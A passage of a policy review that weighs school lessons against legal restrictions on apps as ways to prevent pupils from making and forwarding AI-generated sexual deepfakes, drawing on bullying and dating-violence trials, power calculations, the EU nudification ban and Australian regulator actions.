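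Comparisons between remaining victims can also mislead. Suppose a school has 20 victims, ten with a depression score of 10 and ten with a score of 30, so the average is 20. A programme stops the bullying of the first ten but does nothing for the others. The average among the remaining victims is now 30, although nobody has become more depressed. Random assignment does not solve this, because the programme affects who is still a victim. *Locating and testing the healthy context paradox* likewise says that a programme's effect on bullying partly defines the group that suffers the harm.

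Laninga-Wijnen, Yanagida and colleagues (2023), in *Is there really a healthy context paradox for victims of bullying?*, surveyed the same 3,470 Finnish pupils three times in one school year about bullying, depression, anxiety and self-esteem. In classes with little bullying, victims got worse compared with their own earlier answers as well as with their classmates. The researchers also checked whether pupils with psychological problems were more likely to become victims in such classes, but this did not explain the pattern. However, the differences in bullying between classes did not come from a programme, so something else about the classes could have made victims feel worse.

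The paradox is probably real for bullying, though the average differences in the Dutch trial were small. Applying it to AI-made images is a guess. A girl depicted in a fake nude may blame herself less than a bullied pupil does, because she had no part in making it. But if her school has spent a term saying "we don't do that here", she may feel singled out when it happens to her. By Veenstra's figures, more than four pupils stopped being victims for each one who remained, so reducing abuse is still worthwhile, but schools have reason to keep supporting victims after a campaign seems to have worked.

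### Why few trials would notice harm

Defenders of lessons for everyone reply that most trials find no harm. In *Scoping review*, Guzman-Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues reviewed trials of school mental health programmes based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, and found a negative outcome for only ten of 112 programmes. Jones and colleagues warn against generalising too far from such results, and *Do good*, a reply to critics of these programmes, adds that lessons reach many young people who would otherwise get no help. That argument also has some force for sexual deepfakes, because a school that teaches only the pupils it considers at risk will miss victims it does not know about.

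However, the better the study, the more often it found harm.

| Risk of bias | Studies | Studies with a negative outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Some concerns | 30 | 4 (13%) |
| High | 75 | 2 (3%) |

Careful researchers may find more harm because they recruit more pupils and publish every result. They may also find more false alarms. A trial that tests 28 independent outcomes has about a 51% chance (1 − 0.975^28) of at least one statistically significant harmful result even if the programme does nothing. The true share of harmful programmes could therefore be well above 3% but below 33%.

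Many researchers also do not check for harm. Guzman-Holst and colleagues cite an earlier review of 12 school programmes in which only one final paper mentioned recording adverse events, such as self-harm by a pupil.

Harm from lessons about image abuse is hard to detect, mainly because the behaviour is rare. If 2% of pupils would make a sexual deepfake without the lesson, a trial with 420 pupils in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting harm only if the lesson nearly tripled that rate. To detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 14,000 pupils in each group, or some 820 schools in total after allowing for modest clustering. That is almost ten times as many schools as took part in MYRIAD.

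Other harms would be much easier to detect, because every pupil can answer questions about them. In a trial of ordinary size, researchers could ask pupils whether they think a victim is to blame, whether they would report a friend, how common they believe the behaviour is and whether the lesson upset them. If the answers got worse, a school would have reason to rewrite the lesson before teaching it to the next year group, even though this would not prove that abuse had increased.

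## What the findings imply for AI-made sexual images

No published trial has measured whether a lesson reduces the number of AI-made sexual images, so any estimate has to rely on trials of programmes against bullying, dating violence and the abuse of real nudes. How much of those programmes' benefit carries over depends on how similar the acts are. Forwarding a fake nude is very similar to forwarding a real one, but creating a fake differs from every behaviour the earlier trials studied.

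### How these images differ from the abuse already studied

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each feature of AI-made images should make lessons more or less effective than in those trials.

| Feature | Lessons against making | Lessons against forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary photograph is enough | Less effective | Little difference |
| The maker needs no relationship with the victim | Less effective | Little difference |
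| Making is private and quick | Less effective, except perhaps with curious pupils | Does not apply, since forwarding has an audience |
| One pupil can target many | Less effective, unless prolific makers respond | Less effective, unless whole groups change |
| A single act can do the harm | Less effective | Less effective |

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a study of the technology behind these images, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that a maker needs only a yearbook photograph or a social media post. Schools publish such pictures themselves. In three months, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, received over 100 reports about anonymous accounts that misused pictures from official school websites and social media accounts to target schools and their staff, according to Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse*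 (2026). Some earlier programmes may have worked partly by teaching possible victims to protect themselves, but such skills don't protect a pupil from a classmate who has a school photograph.

Dating violence programmes also teach couples to handle conflict, which doesn't help when a boy makes an image of a girl he has never spoken to. Lessons did worse in the trials on sexual harassment, which is a closer match because it can also happen between students who aren't a couple.

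The apps take only seconds to make an image, according to eSafety. Threats and peer norms do little to deter a pupil who uses one alone at home, but he also has nobody encouraging him and can stop whenever he likes. A pupil who is only curious might be easily put off, while one who wants revenge probably needs more than a lesson.

The number of victims a lesson spares depends on which makers it stops, because some target more classmates than others. Suppose a school has 25 casual makers who each make an image of one classmate and five prolific makers who each make images of ten. If no two makers choose the same person, there are 75 victims. A lesson that stops six casual makers cuts the number of makers by 20% but the number of victims by only 8%. If it stops five casual makers and one prolific one, the number of victims also falls by 20%. Prolific makers seem likely to be harder to persuade,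 but nobody knows whether they are.

Much of the benefit in bullying trials could have come from pupils bullying less often, or from staff stepping in after the first incident, as they do in KiVa. Both help less when one picture can reach the whole year group before an adult hears of it. Prevention is therefore more valuable, but the bullying trials are a less reliable guide to how well it will work.

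Forwarding is a better target for lessons because friends see it and can object, but small improvements may still achieve little. If six pupils each have a 50% chance of forwarding a picture and decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 98%. A lesson that lowers each pupil's chance to 40% reduces that only to 95%. If all six instead follow the first reaction in the group chat, the same lesson reduces the chance of any forwarding from 50% to 40%. Fewer forwards would mean fewer viewers in either case, but a lesson does much more good if it changes how a group of friends reacts together.

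eSafety mentions reports of pupils selling the images, and friends' disapproval may not deter a pupil who can make money from them.

### What the earlier effects would mean for 1,000 pupils

If 3% of the pupils in a school of 1,000 made a sexual deepfake of someone in a given year, there would be 30 makers. This rate is a high assumption, since only 2% of the teenagers in Thorn's 2025 survey said they had ever made one. The odds of a pupil making one would be 30 to 970, or 0.0309. An odds ratio of 0.88, the average effect of dating violence programmes on committing sexual violence, would lower the odds to 0.0272, which means 26.5 makers instead of 30.

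The table repeats the calculation with two other averages from the earlier trials. The last column is the number of pupils a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| Borrowed effect | Cases prevented out of 30 | Range implied by the confidence interval | Pupils needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual violence towards a partner (odds ratio 0.88) | 3.5 | 7 fewer cases to 0.6 more | 35,000 |
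| All physical and sexual dating violence (odds ratio 0.78) | 6.4 | 3 to 9 fewer | 9,800 |
| Cyberbullying (g = −0.18) | 8.2 | 4 to 12 fewer | 5,900 |

These ranges account only for chance in the original trials. They do not allow for inaccurate answers from pupils, or for the possibility that the effects do not carry over to AI-made images. Because making an image is private and needs no contact with the victim, the lessons would probably prevent closer to three or four cases in 30 than eight, and could well prevent none.

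Preventing three cases a year in one school would be worthwhile, particularly if each maker has several victims. Detecting the effect is another matter. The number of pupils needed per group is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of pupils who make such images without the lesson, and p₂ is the share who make them with it. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.0265, n is about 35,000 pupils in each group, assuming pupils are independent. With 100 pupils per school and the same modest clustering as in earlier examples, the trial would need nearly 105,000 pupils in each group, or about 2,100 schools in total. Even with 1,000 pupils per school, it would need almost 1,500 schools, because extra pupils from the same school add little information.

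Nobody is likely to run such a trial, but smaller ones could be useful if they measured something more common. About 19% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had been sent or shown a nude of someone their own age without that person's knowledge. If a lesson reduced this with an odds ratio of 0.78, a trial would need about 1,800 pupils per group before adjusting for clustering, and 107 schools in total after adjusting for it. The 19% is a lifetime figure, so a one-year trial would need to be larger.

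Changes in beliefs are even easier to detect. A trial with about 42 schools could detect a change of 0.15 standard deviations in how much harm pupils think a fake image can do, or in how many of their friends they think would object. If a lesson failed to change even these beliefs, a school could drop it without waiting for a larger trial.

Researchers could also observe pupils' behaviour in a simulation, much as the fake pornography site was used to observe adults. They could post an embarrassing but non-sexual picture of an invented pupil in a mock group chat and record who forwarded it, who objected and who told an adult. Pupils would guess the purpose if the test came straight after the lesson, so it would have to come months later and look unrelated. If several teams used the same simulation and survey questions, reviewers could eventually combine their results to study effects too small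 for any one trial to detect.

### The lesson the evidence favours

In *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education*, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2014) looked for features that successful programmes share. They examined 31 meta-analyses of programmes to prevent problems such as drug use, violence, risky sex and eating disorders. For each feature, they counted how many meta-analyses had linked it to significantly larger or smaller effects.

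| Feature | Larger effect | No difference | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active practice rather than lectures | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| More than one session | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| More than about 12 sessions | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Based on theory or known causes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pupils lead or help to lead | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Police officers lead | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The result for active practice, such as role-play and rehearsal, is the most convincing. The results on length suggest that one session is too few but a very long course adds little. The advice to target known causes is sensible but has less support than the review's conclusions imply. Only three meta-analyses tested it, and the one that found the opposite covered school violence, the subject closest to image abuse.

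The meta-analyses date from 1990 to 2013, and many cover behaviour that mainly harms the pupil who does it. This kind of count also has the same weakness as the moderator analyses in the bullying reviews, because many of the features occur together, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Their account of early drug education is still a useful warning. Those programmes assumed that teenagers took drugs because they did not understand the consequences, and largely failed. Later programmes, which taught pupils to judge and resist pressure from friends, did better. Most teenagers already know that sexual deepfakes are illegal and harmful, so a lesson that only informs them could repeat the mistake.

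The best available design is probably a course of about seven 45-minute lessons, which would reach the five hours associated with larger effects in the cyberbullying trials. Only one or two lessons need to be about AI. Jones and colleagues recommend covering online problems in existing programmes on bullying and sex education, partly because schools have little time. That makes sense for sexual deepfakes because they raise the same questions of consent and loyalty to friends as other image abuse, and most of the deepfake makers in the Australian interviews had also shared real nudes.

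In a lesson about the decision to make a fake sexual image, pupils could discuss a boy who is alone with a classmate's photograph and tells himself that a fake hurts nobody. They would answer that excuse in their own words and work out what he could do instead. The teacher would not name or demonstrate any tool.

In a lesson on forwarding, groups of friends could imagine that a picture has arrived in their chat and rehearse what to type. One pupil would practise objecting first, and the others would practise backing that pupil up, since a single objection is easy to ignore. They could then rehearse telling a member of staff. Well-connected pupils might lead part of the lesson, although the evidence for peer leaders is mixed. If a survey at the school shows that most pupils condemn the images, the teacher can tell the class. A short session the following year could repeat the practice, though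 the only meta-analysis in the review that tested such follow-up sessions was about smoking.

The best age to start is uncertain. Anti-bullying programmes seem to work better before 13, but the New Hampshire review included eight meta-analyses that compared middle and high schools, and their results were mixed. Three found better results for high school pupils, one found better results for younger pupils and four found no difference. Starting at about 12 and returning to the subject at 14 or 15 would at least reach pupils before most known incidents occur.

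Even well-designed lessons may not be enough. In New York, building-wide measures reduced harassment, but lessons alone did not. A school that teaches pupils to report AI-made sexual images therefore also needs someone who will deal with each report the same day.

### What legal information is for

Legal information still belongs in the course, even though it is unlikely to prevent much abuse. About one in five teenagers think making these images of another minor is legal, and a teacher can correct this in minutes. In places where prosecutors can bring felony charges against a 14-year-old, it is also only fair to tell him beforehand, whether or not the knowledge would stop him.

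Witnesses and victims may need the information more than possible offenders do, because they have to know how to report a picture without getting into trouble. Pupils also need to hear that the law covers both making and forwarding fakes.

To deter pupils, a teacher would do better to describe truthfully what the school does when someone reports an image, and how soon it acts, than to dwell on the maximum prison sentence. Pupils in Cleveland still remembered most of what they had learned about the law six months later, so class time is better spent on practice than on repeating the penalties in every lesson.

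### The case for restricting the tools

Unlike insulting a classmate, making a sexual deepfake depends on somebody else's product, which a government can try to remove. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on a ban, said of the new rules, "Now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make nude images of female classmates from ordinary clothed photographs. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), who classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or could have done so in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, cite the Almendralejo case to argue for controls on what a tool will generate. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard for its users could have protected them. A collection of news reports can show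 where a control might work, but not how many pupils it would stop.

Restrictions have an advantage over lessons because they do not depend on a pupil remembering anything or caring about the victim. In the school with 30 makers, a restriction that made one in five would-be makers give up would prevent as many cases as a lesson that prevented six. Many teenagers find the tools through social media, so removing advertisements and easy downloads might stop some of those who are only curious.

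The EU's ban, the largest attempt so far, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Under the legal text quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), companies may not put on the market an AI system that produces realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems intended for these purposes, and to general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

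National authorities enforce the ban. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000, which may not deter an operator outside Europe who doubts that anyone will collect it.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that on the first morning of the ban, Indicator found nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites still accessible in Germany and Italy. Their main safeguard seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm that they had consent. When Indicator tried ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Unlike the warnings that stopped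 some adults in experiments, these pop-ups come from a company that wants the user to continue.

One morning is far too soon to judge a law. The result shows that the ban alone did not secure compliance, but results may be quite different once authorities have investigated a few companies.

In November 2025, a British company withdrew three services from Australia after a formal warning from eSafety. The services had been receiving about 100,000 Australian visits a month, and eSafety had found that pupils used two of the company's services to make sexual deepfakes of their peers. The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said "we believe it will have a tangible impact" on the number of victims in schools, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. There seems to be no count of victims before and after the withdrawal that could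 test this expectation.

Some users may have moved to other services. eSafety reported that one of these was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month by March 2026, after a sharp rise over about six months, and took action against it too. If all these visits came from people who had lost access to the first three services, they would replace two-fifths of the lost traffic. The remaining visitors may have stopped or gone elsewhere, and some of the rise may have been unrelated to the withdrawal. The visit counts are also weak evidence about pupils, since most visitors could be adults.

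The regulator has since moved on to age checks. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* describes codes that require AI services to keep under-18s from generating sexually explicit material. Three more services left Australia after the regulator enforced these codes. An age check that worked would protect classmates nearly as well as a ban. Australia has also given the regulator power to order the removal or blocking of apps and websites used mainly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

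### Whether pupils would simply find another tool

Sceptics reply that the tools will remain available whatever a government does. Ding and colleagues describe a cycle in which one app or model disappears and another soon replaces it. After Reddit banned a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018, many members moved to a dedicated website. Developers have also adapted freely downloadable AI models into tens of thousands of versions meant for sexual images, which regulators cannot switch off once people have them on their own computers.

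App stores already prohibit these apps, with limited success. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company. Every account could download dozens of apps capable of making fake nudes, even with parental controls on. Both stores showed the accounts advertisements for such apps and relied on developers to choose the age ratings. Apps that the companies later removed from the stores still worked on the test phones. The group found 135 apps with a total of 5.5 billion downloads, but that total includes downloads by people who wanted the apps for other things, such as ordinary photo editing.

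These findings support two different conclusions. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026), a campaigner at the women's rights group UltraViolet, holds the two companies responsible for continuing to host the tools. On this view, the rules have failed because the companies have not enforced them, and stricter enforcement would help. A sceptic could answer that if two of the richest companies in the world cannot keep such apps out of their own stores, a national regulator has little hope of controlling anonymous websites. The first view seems more plausible for app stores, since Apple announced tighter rules three days after the investigators contacted it. The sceptic has a better case on foreign websites and downloaded models.

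Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology that support the abuse, including search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. They do not conclude that restrictions are useless, but argue that policymakers need to consider how these technologies work together. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief about fake images of women in the European Parliament, calls for payment firms and website hosts to have legal duties. It also calls for the EU ban to cover websites that lead users to the tools, and for governments to judge success by how much abuse they prevent instead of how many images they take down.

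A restriction can work without removing every tool. A 14-year-old who finds his usual app gone may not know how to run a model on a computer, and he may reconsider while looking for a replacement. But pupils who keep access could make images for the others, so even if a restriction halved the number of makers, the number of victims might hardly change.

Restrictions on the tools do nothing about a picture that is already in a group chat. Lessons are most likely to influence whether pupils forward or report images, so a government that bans the tools still has a reason to teach. Restrictions probably have more potential than lessons to prevent pupils from making images, because they can affect a pupil whom no lesson would persuade. Neither approach has yet been shown to reduce the number of victims.

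The EU ban could provide some evidence. If it halved the share of pupils who make an image in a year, from 3% to 1.5%, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the change with two anonymous surveys, each covering about 3,600 pupils inside the EU and 3,600 outside it. They would need to run the first survey soon, while most of the websites are still online, and the second after a year or two of enforcement. They would also need to choose pupils individually across each region, since sampling whole schools would require more pupils.
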